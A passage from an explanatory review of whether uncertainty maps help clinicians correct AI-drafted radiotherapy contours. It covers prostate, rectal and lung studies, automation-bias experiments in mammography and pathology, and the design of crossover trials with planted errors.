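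| 20% | 7% slower | 17% faster |
| 45% | 56% slower | 21% slower |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. The prostate oncologists had 35 patients to remember, compared with ten in the rectal study, and they got more practice within the first session, which left less to learn afterwards. But their break could be as short as four weeks, rather than two months. A repetition effect of 10% or 20% seems quite plausible, and would account for most or all of the time oncologist D saved.

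Repetition less fully explains where the oncologists edited. If practice had only made them quicker or less thorough, we might expect edits to fall by a similar proportion everywhere. But prostate edits fell most where the networks agreed, which suggests that the map had some influence.

Even this pattern could have another explanation. After correcting 35 good drafts, the oncologists may have learned that the model was usually right and started editing only where something looked clearly wrong. The networks would often have disagreed in those places, so edits could have shifted away from the blue areas even without a map. Comparing the results with those of a second group that repeated the task without the map would have distinguished between the two explanations.

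### Other differences between the experiments

The two experiments also differed in what they showed the clinicians:

| | Prostate study | Rectal study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 oncologists | 6 clinicians |
| Patients | 35 | 10 |
| Structures | Prostate and rectum | Mesorectum |
| Draft contour | Made by ten networks | Drawn by an expert, presented as a model's |
| Uncertainty map | Disagreement between networks | Disagreement between experts, presented as a model's |
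| When clinicians had the map | Always in the second session | For half of the patients in each session |
| Timing | Noted by the oncologists | Screen recordings |

The simulated map marks places where experts actually drew different borders, so a lack of benefit is harder to blame on a bad map. But it shows only where experts disagree, so the rectal study didn't test whether a map helps with errors caused by gaps in a model's training.

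The effect of an uncertainty map may also depend on the structure being contoured. In the prostate study, the map was associated with less editing of the prostate but not of the rectum, so even a real effect in one organ may not carry over to another. The mesorectum differs from both, and neither experiment was large enough to show whether anatomy explains the difference in results.

Both experiments used drafts that needed little correction, which left little for an uncertainty map to improve. In the prostate study, the median Dice between the draft and the edited contour was 0.97 to 0.99 in the first session. Those figures probably overstate the draft's accuracy, because the oncologists made their contours by editing the draft. A clinician may need only a few minutes to review such a draft, and reading the map takes some of that time.

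I would give the rectal study more weight on speed because of its counterbalanced order and independent timing. The prostate study is more relevant to what clinicians do with a real ensemble map, though it can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of practice.

### What fewer edits can mean

Reduced editing is good if the clinician stops making changes that don't matter, but bad if she stops correcting errors. Either would make her final contour more similar to the model's.

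Suppose the reference contour of a prostate contains 1,000 voxels. The model also marks 1,000, but misses 20 that belong to the prostate and includes 20 that don't, so it makes 40 errors. Without a map, a clinician changes 80 voxels. She corrects all 40 errors but also changes 40 voxels that were right, half of them by adding tissue and half by removing it. With a map, she changes only 40 voxels. The table shows two ways this could happen:

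| | Errors corrected | Correct voxels changed | Dice with the model's contour | Dice with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the map | 40 | 40 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| With the map, no needless edits | 40 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| With the map, all errors missed | 0 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

With the map, the number of edits halves in both cases, and Dice between the corrected contour and the model's contour rises from 0.96 to 0.98. The clinician might also save the same amount of time in both. Only comparing the corrected contours with the reference shows that the contour improved in one case and worsened in the other.

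The prostate study measured edits only against the model's contour, so its results fit either case, but there are reasons to favour the harmless one. The drafts were good, and the networks had learned from contours by local oncologists who followed the same guidelines. Ten such networks are usually right where they agree, and many of the abandoned edits may have reflected small differences in preference.

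But networks trained on the same contours can also make the same mistake. An edit in a blue area is then especially valuable, because it corrects an error that the map doesn't show. If some of the abandoned edits would have corrected such errors, the map removed the only check on them. Rogowski and colleagues warn of a related danger, that relying on the map could lead to overconfidence in wrongly labelled regions if a model's training data don't match local contouring practice.

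The prostate volumes and the amount of contour redrawn also varied less between oncologists in the second session. This isn't conclusive either, since the oncologists had all started from the same draft.

The rectal study offers a limited test of the harmless explanation, that maps reduce editing by discouraging needless changes. Its drafts were expert contours, so clinicians probably made many of their edits out of preference, and a map could have discouraged these. The map didn't measurably reduce editing, perhaps because the clinicians had little trust in it.

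### Edits as a test of the map

The same problem affects studies that use edits to judge an uncertainty map. *Is Monte Carlo uncertainty a good predictor of manual adjustments* (Ionescu, Looney and colleagues) tests whether a model's uncertainty predicts where clinicians will change its contours. *Leveraging network uncertainty to identify regions in rectal cancer clinical target volume* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses uncertainty to look for regions likely to need manual edits.

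Comparing an uncertainty map with clinicians' corrections is a reasonable way to test the map if the clinicians edit without seeing it. If they can see it, their edits may follow it. Suppose that clinicians without the map change 100 voxels in areas of low uncertainty and 100 in areas of high uncertainty, so the uncertain areas contain 50% of the edits. If showing the map halves the edits in low-uncertainty areas and changes nothing else, the uncertain areas contain 100 of 150 edits, or 67%. The map then appears better at predicting corrections, although only the clinicians' behaviour has changed.

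An independent reference would avoid this. Other researchers could still produce one for the prostate study, because Rogowski's team have released the scans, the maps and the oncologists' contours as a public dataset called LUND-PROBE. A panel that had not taken part could compare the contours from both sessions without knowing which session each came from. Its judgments would be most informative in the blue areas that an oncologist edited in the first session but not the second. The panel could also settle whether oncologist B's heavy edits in the unusual prostate case were necessary. A stricter design would insert known errors into the drafts before clinicians see them.

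### A lung cancer study with poorer contours

The clinicians in the rectal study suggested that uncertainty maps are more useful when a model's draft contours are poor. Maruccio, Eppinga and colleagues (2024) examined such a model with one radiation oncologist in *Clinical assessment of deep learning-based uncertainty maps in lung cancer segmentation*. Maruccio's 2023 thesis of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

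The model outlined lung tumours on CT and reached an average Dice of only 0.60, even though the researchers had cropped each scan to within 1 cm of the tumour. They ran it 25 times per patient with dropout and used entropy as the uncertainty map. The oncologist then saw the CT and the reference tumour outline for 42 test patients, but not the map. For each patient, the oncologist predicted whether the segmentation's uncertainty would be low, intermediate or high, and pointed to the area where it would be highest.

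Maruccio compared these predictions with two scores. Mean uncertainty is the average over all voxels in the image. Relative uncertainty volume is the volume of the highly uncertain region divided by the volume of the tumour. The AUROC here measures how well each score separates the patients in the high-uncertainty group from those in the low-uncertainty group:

| Score | Correlation with the oncologist's rating | AUROC, intermediate counted as low | AUROC, intermediate counted as high |
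|---|---|---|---|
| Mean uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Relative uncertainty volume | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

In the published examples, the areas the oncologist pointed out also generally matched the brighter parts of the map. These areas were often near blood vessels, the diaphragm or the mediastinum (the space between the lungs), where the tumour's edge is hard to see on CT.

This agreement shows that the map reflects a real difficulty, but not that it helps. An oncologist who already expects trouble near the diaphragm would check there anyway. The map would add more by marking an error she did not expect, but in this experiment such a mark would count as a disagreement. The oncologist also judged how difficult each tumour was to outline, not the model's contour, so the correlations don't measure how well the scores detect bad segmentations.

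One example in the thesis shows how a map could be more useful. The model marked no tumour, but its probability and uncertainty maps both showed something where a clinician had outlined one. A reviewer who saw only the empty mask might have missed the tumour. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the maps would help in this way.

The thesis also suggests that clinicians could accept contours with low uncertainty without a second check. The experiment doesn't support that, because nobody edited a contour and only one oncologist gave an opinion. The model was also overconfident at high probabilities, and a tumour that looks easy to contour can still be contoured wrongly.

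### Correcting only the most uncertain voxels

*Potential of semi-automated uncertainty-guided segmentation to reduce editing effort* (Eek, van Aalst and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much an uncertainty map could improve a mediocre draft if clinicians followed it exactly. The study used MRI scans of ten prostate cancer patients and a network with dropout whose contours had a Dice of 0.80. Software did the editing in place of clinicians, replacing the label of every voxel whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold with the label from a manual reference contour.

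When the software corrected only voxels with an uncertainty above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, Dice rose from 0.80 to 0.87 and the length of contour that still needed redrawing fell by half. The researchers also made new treatment plans from the partly corrected contours and found that the corrections removed about half of the error in the dose to the target. Lowering the threshold improved geometric accuracy further, but correcting the most uncertain voxels gave the largest gain.

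These results support using maps more strongly than the experiments with good drafts do. A draft with a Dice of 0.80 needs much more correction, and if the errors are concentrated in a small marked region, a clinician could fix many of them quickly. Eek and colleagues propose turning the map into regions to correct and regions to leave alone, because clinicians find voxel-by-voxel values hard to act on.

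As in the DeferredSeg experiments, however, the simulated editor was probably more accurate than a real clinician would be where the border is unclear. Halving the length of contour to redraw might not halve the editing time. At the threshold of 0.8, half of the necessary corrections were in voxels that the software would have marked to be left unchanged.

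## How clinicians respond when the model is wrong

The oncologists in Lund made fewer edits where the networks agreed, which does no harm as long as the networks are right. When a model is wrong, automation bias can lead a clinician to miss a problem the software didn't flag (an omission error) or accept an incorrect output (a commission error). A related effect is anchoring, where the first value a person sees biases their later judgement towards it. Anchoring can affect even a clinician who edits carefully, because she starts from the model's contour and may stop correcting it too soon.

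The clearest experiments on wrong advice come from mammography, pathology and data entry, where people choose a category or a number instead of editing a contour. In radiotherapy, the best evidence comes from comparing drafts that oncologists edited with contours they drew by hand.

### Two oncologists and a mediocre prostate draft

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, asked two oncologists with more than ten years' experience each to outline the prostate and nearby organs on CT scans of 15 patients. Each oncologist contoured every patient twice by hand, at least two weeks apart. The researchers told the oncologists there were 30 patients so that they would not look for repeats. Two months later, the oncologists twice edited contours from Limbus, a commercial tool, for the same patients,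 without seeing the earlier contours. A panel of one radiologist and two prostate oncologists then agreed on reference contours.

Editing a common draft made the oncologists much more consistent. Dice between their prostate contours rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the draft, and the 95th percentile Hausdorff distance fell from 15.9 to 4.7 mm. Their agreement with the panel, which the researchers measured in 25 patients, did not improve in the same way:

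| Contour compared with the panel's | Dice, prostate | 95th percentile distance, prostate | Dice, rectum | Dice, bladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 0.74 | 9.7 mm | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist, by hand | 0.85 | 5.8 mm | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist, edited draft | 0.81 | 8.3 mm | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Second oncologist, by hand | 0.83 | 5.4 mm | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Second oncologist, edited draft | 0.80 | 11.8 mm | 0.86 | 0.94 |

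On the prostate, both oncologists improved the draft, but their edited contours were still worse than those they drew by hand. Their edits closed about two-thirds of the gap in Dice between the draft and their manual contours. On the bladder, where the draft was good, editing it gave slightly better results than drawing by hand.

Starting from the same draft seems to have made both people's prostate contours less accurate than those they would have drawn alone, as well as more alike. Practice is unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy, since the editing came second and practice should have helped.

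It is harder to say whether this was automation bias. Arjmandi and colleagues infer bias from the accuracy figures alone, and they also suggest that the oncologists may have noticed the remaining errors and judged the contours good enough. The researchers did not interview the oncologists about their edits, time the edits, or plant errors to test whether the oncologists could find a mistake that clearly mattered. Neither explanation easily accounts for the second oncologist's prostate distance, which rose from 9.7 mm in the draft to 11.8 mm after editing, because leaving errors in place can't make a contour worse. The paper doesn't say whether the panel's two oncologists were the participants. If they were, the reference might resemble their manual contours for that reason.

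The dose calculations don't settle the question. When the researchers applied a plan made for the panel's contour to the other contours, the edited drafts got better target coverage than the manual contours, even though they matched the panel's contour less closely. The edited drafts were too small in the middle of the prostate, and a smaller target is easier to cover. When the researchers made a new plan for each contour, every plan met the hospital's dose limits. This is only partly reassuring, because a plan for a contour that is too small can meet the limits while underdosing the part of the prostate outside the contour.

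### Wrong advice in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suspicious of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The researchers gave correct suggestions for the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong ones for 12 of the other 40.

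| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence that a wrong answer on the screen can override a specialist's judgement. But the figures compare right advice with wrong advice, without a baseline of no advice, so the gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers includes any benefit from correct suggestions. The researchers also simulated the AI, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the results can't be applied directly to a deployed tool.

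The ten correct suggestions at the start may have led users to trust the system too much. The same could happen in a department that first tests a contouring tool on easy cases. However, a larger experiment on data entry, described below, found no lasting effect from three right or three wrong suggestions at the start.

A clinician can accept most of a contour and correct the rest, which they can't do with a BI-RADS category. Wrong advice about one edge may therefore do less damage than a wrong category, but it may be harder to notice.

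### Correct estimates overturned in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how often a person who was right without AI became wrong with it. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the specialists repeated the task with estimates from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half the images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test.

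In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the specialist switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38 (7% of all assisted estimates). *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) also reports 7%, but from the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

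The denominator of the 7% figure includes estimates for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. But people give different answers when they repeat a difficult estimate, so some of the 38 would probably have crossed the threshold anyway. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

The AI also reduced the average error in the specialists' estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one, even though more of their switches towards the AI were harmful than helpful.

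Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by treating the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × AI's estimate

A w of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and a w of 1 means they copied it. Fitting a similar model to all 560 estimates gave the AI a weight of 0.44 and the specialist's first estimate a weight of 0.55. Suppose a specialist correctly estimates 20% and the AI gives 40%. With w = 0.44, the final estimate is 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.8%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold even though it is closer to the specialist's first estimate than to the AI's.

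The weight probably overstates the AI's influence. A second look at the image gives the specialist new information about the true percentage, and the AI's estimate is also related to that percentage, so some of the movement towards the AI's estimate would have happened even if the specialist hadn't seen it.

Something similar could explain the prostate results. An oncologist who moves a misplaced edge halfway to where she would have drawn it may feel that she has checked the draft, even though half of the error remains.

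### When correcting takes effort

Clinicians can approve a contour with one click, but redrawing it can take minutes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such a difference in effort on 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly from an AI. Half only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect. The rest also had to type the right value.

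Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as an example of automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics, accuracy was about the same in both groups. The extra effort therefore discouraged needless corrections as well as necessary ones, and the same could happen with contours.

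Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than the design of the task. Sceptical workers made more needless corrections but missed fewer errors, and were more accurate overall. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

How often workers caught errors also depended on the type of error. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the reporting rules. Contour errors also vary in how easy they are to spot. Stray voxels outside the body are obvious, while a smooth target that follows an outdated guideline looks correct to anyone who doesn't check the guideline.

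Online workers have less at stake than an oncologist approving a treatment. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when specialists did tasks from their own jobs. All four reviewed studies that found no such bias had used specialists in this way. The mammography results show that expertise is not enough protection against automation bias, but I would not use Beck's percentages to predict clinicians' behavior.

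### Explanations and stated confidence

Dratsch has suggested that software could reduce automation bias by showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). He also proposed teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment didn't test any of these measures.

A fair test would vary the explanation or the stated confidence while the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and count the two cases separately. Suppose an explanation makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, whether or not it is correct:

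| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 30% | 40% |
| Right decisions if the AI is right in 90% of cases | 79% | 87% |
| Right decisions if the AI is right in 40% of cases | 74% | 72% |

The explanation has increased clinicians' trust in the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. It still improves accuracy on ordinary scans, because the AI is usually right about them, but it makes decisions worse on unusual scans, where the AI is mostly wrong. A trial that used only ordinary scans would miss the harm.

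Measured results on how clinicians respond to model errors are patchy. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. A written critique that gives a false reason could likewise lead a clinician to change a correct contour.

Warnings and labels may do little to protect clinicians from wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites related work by Gaube and colleagues, who labelled the same kind of advice as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong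 advice reduced clinicians' accuracy under both labels.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes closer to testing the effect of stated confidence. Radiology residents saw an AI's numerical estimate of cancer risk, which was sometimes wrong, and the researchers counted how often the residents' answers matched the wrong suggestion. The wrong estimates came with a written interpretation, so a match doesn't show whether the number or the text persuaded the resident.

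Confidence can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed the BI-RADS category gave mixed reasons, including that the output showed something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so they had apparently become surer without finding anything new in the image.

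The pathology specialists also became more confident with AI, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and they relied on it more when they felt more confident. The AI's estimate always appeared with explanations, including example images and the cells the model had detected, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made the specialists more careful or more trusting.

A fluent but unsupported explanation of a contour could influence clinicians more than a numerical score. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible for generative models in general, but the studies it reviewed did not test it directly.

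### Experience, time pressure and workload

Experience usually reduces the influence of wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern. Nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI, which wrongly marked normal vessels on some scans. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

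Software aids can still harm the performance of skilled readers more than that of less skilled ones. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. A reader who finds most cancers unaided has more correct judgements that the software can undo. An average over all readers would have hidden both effects.

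Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving the specialists a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The specialists abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference is uncertain because each group had only 19 cases. Across all cases, the weight specialists gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, a statistically significant increase.

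Time pressure in a busy clinic comes from the number of patients waiting, which a ten-second countdown imitates poorly. Online adaptive radiotherapy may be closer to the experiment, because staff correct the contours while the patient is on the treatment table. The clinicians interviewed by Huet-Dastarac's team thought red and green flags would be most useful there. If time pressure makes people rely more on what they see on the screen, a wrong green flag could also do the most harm in that setting.

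### Do flags reduce over-reliance or increase it?

The argument for flags is that they direct a reviewer's limited attention to where she is likely to find something. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) supports this. The researchers tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI marks, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas. According to RSNA, reading time did not clearly change, so the radiologists seem to have used the same time better.

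The same radiologists spent less time looking at the rest of the breast, which is efficient if the AI has marked every cancer but could lead them to miss any it hasn't marked.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how clinicians read mammograms when AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with marks from a commercial system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. The median reader found 71% of these without AI but only 39% with it. The readers also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second when reading these cases with AI (0.44 compared with 0.47).

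This is the best evidence that people treat an unmarked area as cleared, but the readers may instead have become less willing to recall women in the second round. That would reduce false alarms and also make them miss more cancers. Of 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without. If they had simply followed the marks, they should have done worse with AI. The AI round always came second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the marks from a general drop in willingness to recall. The difference in eye movements is consistent with less searching, but it is small.

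The readers may also have used the system's suspicion scores. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI had placed three false marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did so with it. A low score beside a mark may have reassured them. This is only one example, but it suggests that a displayed score can weaken the effect of the mark beside it.

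*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also found fewer false alarms and more missed cancers when radiologists used AI. They cleared 28% more of the healthy women but found 7% fewer of the cancers, and their average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. This trade-off might suit a screening programme that recalls too many healthy women. In contouring, the equivalent would be fewer needless edits but more missed errors.

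An uncertainty map flags where a segmentation may be wrong, which invites the clinician to disagree with the model and should reduce over-reliance in the flagged regions. AI marks on a mammogram work differently because they show where the AI suspects cancer, so a reader who follows them is agreeing with it. Over-reliance is a problem in unmarked regions with both tools, since readers may take the absence of a mark as approval.

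Too many false flags could cause the opposite problem, in which people reject the software's information even when it is right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a multi-society statement, calls this algorithmic aversion. The clinicians in the rectal cancer experiment had little trust in the map, so they may have been closer to algorithmic aversion than to automation bias. False flags also take time. In Taib's experiment, according to AuntMinnie, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks.

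Flags can help and harm the same reviewer, so the net effect depends on how many of the errors they cover. Suppose a clinician finds 71% of a model's errors unaided. With flags, she finds 90% of the flagged errors but only 39% of the others. If the flags cover a share c of all errors, she finds

0.90c + 0.39(1 − c)

| Share of errors flagged | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| No flags shown | 71% |
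| 50% | 65% |
| 63% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% |

The flags would have to cover more than 63% of the errors to help. The 71% and 39% come from Taib's readers and the 90% is a guess, so the break-even point for contouring is unknown. If clinicians kept searching unflagged regions as carefully as before, any flag that helped them find an error would be a gain.

Existing segmentation flags differ in how many errors they cover. In the lymph node study by Brioso and colleagues, flagging the most uncertain 0.5% of each scan covered more than 63% of both the wrongly added and the missed voxels. The error-predicting network that Paul and colleagues tested covered only about half of the errors far from the contour, so an unflagged region there could easily mislead a reviewer.

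## Testing and introducing a self-assessing tool in a clinic

A hospital can use old scans to measure what share of a model's errors fall in the regions it flags. To measure how the flags change clinicians' chance of correcting errors inside and outside those regions, researchers need an experiment in which they know where the errors are, which usually means adding some deliberately.

### Hazard tests with planted errors

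Hazard testing means planting errors to see whether staff catch them. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, tried it on the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that draws contours and plans treatments automatically. They deleted ten slices from one target contour and one whole side of another, then asked medical physicists to approve the contours for planning. The physicists thought they were testing how easy the software was to use. The first physicist found half of the errors. A display bug then forced the researchers to restart with fewer patients and only the deleted-slices error, which every physicist missed.

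The physicists were not used to being responsible for contours, so oncologists might have done better. In another part of the study, a radiation therapist pointed out every planted error in a set of CT scans but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. Researchers should therefore record what people approve as well as what they notice.

Counting only the errors that reviewers catch hides their false alarms. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), five physicists reviewed 20 automatic plans for prostate cancer, four of which had the wrong safety margin around the target. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but the published percentages imply that they also wrongly flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins.

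Court's team later asked the physicists to review some of the plans again, after the subject of margins had come up. One physicist who had never flagged a margin began flagging them. Participants who know what kind of error to expect may therefore search differently than they would in a clinic.

### Real maps, uninformative maps and no maps

Suppose 12 oncologists edit draft contours for 40 past patients in two rounds, with a break of several weeks between them. Each oncologist has a map for half of the patients in the first round and for the other half in the second. Researchers assign the oncologists at random to four groups of three:

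| Group | Round 1, patients 1–20 | Round 1, patients 21–40 | Round 2, patients 1–20 | Round 2, patients 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Real map | No map | No map | Real map |
| B | No map | Real map | Real map | No map |
| C | Uninformative map | No map | No map | Uninformative map |
| D | No map | Uninformative map | Uninformative map | No map |

In this randomised crossover, each oncologist works both with and without a map, so differences in skill between oncologists can't alone explain a difference between the two conditions. The order is counterbalanced, so practice shouldn't favour either condition.

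The break, or washout period, gives the oncologists time to forget individual patients. It can't replace the balanced order, since clinicians in the rectal cancer experiment were still much faster in the second session, even after a two-month break. The researchers should also plant different errors in the second round, because an oncologist may well remember a bladder contour with a piece missing.

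If oncologists correct only 60% of the errors outside the flagged regions, the flags may have discouraged them from looking there, or those errors may be hard to see. Comparing these results with the reviews done without a map separates the two explanations, because those reviews show how hard the same errors are to find when nothing is flagged.

The uninformative map tests whether the location of the flags matters, because any map might make people more careful, or reassure them that someone has already checked the contour. It should look like the real map and mark the same amount of tissue, but in places unrelated to the errors. Researchers could make one by moving the real flags to random positions along the contour. If both maps improve error correction equally, the improvement doesn't come from the information in the real map, and a written reminder might work just as well. Zhu proposes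 a similar control for systems that prompt clinicians for clicks, in which the prompts are for random places and require the same total effort.

The two kinds of map go to different oncologists because someone who notices that one map is useless may stop trusting the other. The study should use only past cases, so that a misleading map or planted error can't affect anyone's treatment, and the researchers should explain the deception afterwards.

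Some planted errors should lie in regions the uncertainty map flags and others outside them. Without enough errors outside, the study can't show whether the map has made oncologists less careful in unflagged regions. The errors should also vary in how easy they are to spot.

Researchers can accidentally reveal an error they plant in a segmentation. If they move the contour but leave the uncertainty map unchanged, the bright band on the map still shows the model's original edge. They can avoid this by using the tool's real failures from past scans, if they find enough of them.

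Finally, the study needs a reference contour from experts who have not seen the AI's draft, because an edited draft is not an independent reference. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, a study of bladder cancer, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues found that the accuracy of physician-checked contours depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's draft.

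Blinded judges can provide a second check. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, four radiation oncologists each judged six sets of contours without knowing who had drawn them or how. Each oncologist saw one set they had drawn by hand, one they had made by editing an automatic draft, and four that could include colleagues' work. Blinding stops judges from favouring a method, but a contour that looks acceptable can still be wrong.

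### Errors corrected, contours spoiled and time

The main result should be the share of errors that clinicians correct, with separate figures for flagged and unflagged regions. The researchers need to decide in advance how close to the reference a contour has to be for an error to count as corrected. They should also count how often clinicians move a correct part of a contour away from the reference. A map that leads clinicians to redraw everything near a flag could increase both the share of errors corrected and the number of correct parts made worse.

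The software should time each review from opening the patient's file to approving the contour, so that the total includes time spent reading the map. It should also record the number of edits at each level of uncertainty, divided by the number of voxels near the contour at that level. Otherwise, a change in where edits occur might only reflect how much tissue the map colours blue or red. For reviews without a map, researchers can look up the uncertainty values afterwards, as in the prostate study.

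Zhu adds that the analysis should allow for differences between clinicians and between cases. Twelve oncologists reviewing 40 patients produce 480 contours per round, but these are not independent, because if one patient's tumour is unusually hard to see, all 12 may contour it wrongly.

### Weight given to advice

To measure reliance directly, researchers can calculate how far a person moved towards the software's answer. Besides the single weight they fitted to all the tumour cell estimates, Rosbach and colleagues calculated one for each estimate:

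weight of advice = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Here "own" is the person's first estimate, made without AI. If a specialist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the specialist's final estimate is 28%, the weight is 8 / (12 + 8) = 0.40. The average weight was 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one.

The formula wrongly gives a positive weight when an estimate moves away from the AI's. If the same specialist lowers the estimate from 20% to 15% when the AI's is 40%, the weight is 5 / (25 + 5) = 0.17. Researchers should count such cases separately.

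Something similar works for contours. The clinician first draws the structure by hand and later edits the model's draft. The researchers take the voxels where these two contours disagree and calculate the share where her edited contour agrees with the model. They do this separately for voxels where the model is right and where it is wrong. Suppose the contours disagree on 100 voxels, and the model is right about 60 of them:

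| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model where it is right (60 voxels) | 54 (90%) | 57 (95%) |
| Follows the model where it is wrong (40 voxels) | 10 (25%) | 16 (40%) |
| Weight given to the model overall | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Voxels with the right final label | 84 | 81 |

With the map, she trusts the model more in both groups of voxels, and her final contour is slightly worse. The overall weight alone would not show this. If she relied on the model appropriately, the first row would rise and the second would fall.

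Some clinicians should also draw the structure by hand a second time, without the draft, to show how many voxels change anyway.

### When flags break even

Suppose the experiment shows that clinicians correct 80% of errors without flags. With flags, they correct 95% of flagged errors but only 60% of unflagged ones. Putting these figures into the earlier break-even formula, where c is the share of errors the flags cover, gives the share corrected:

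0.95c + 0.60(1 − c)

For every 100 errors, this gives:

| Share of errors flagged | Flagged errors corrected | Unflagged errors corrected | Total corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags shown | – | – | 80 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 30 | 77.5 |
| 60% | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| 80% | 76 | 12 | 88 |

The flags break even on accuracy when coverage c = (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or about 57%. At 60% coverage they barely improve accuracy, but they could still be worth having if they save time.

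The coverage, c, in this formula has to be measured on the tool's real errors. If researchers plant half of the experiment's errors inside flagged regions and half outside, clinicians will correct 77.5% of them, and the flags will appear harmful. If the same flags cover 80% of the tool's real errors, clinicians should correct 88% in practice. The experiment measures how often clinicians correct flagged errors (95%) and unflagged errors (60%), and a check on old scans measures c.

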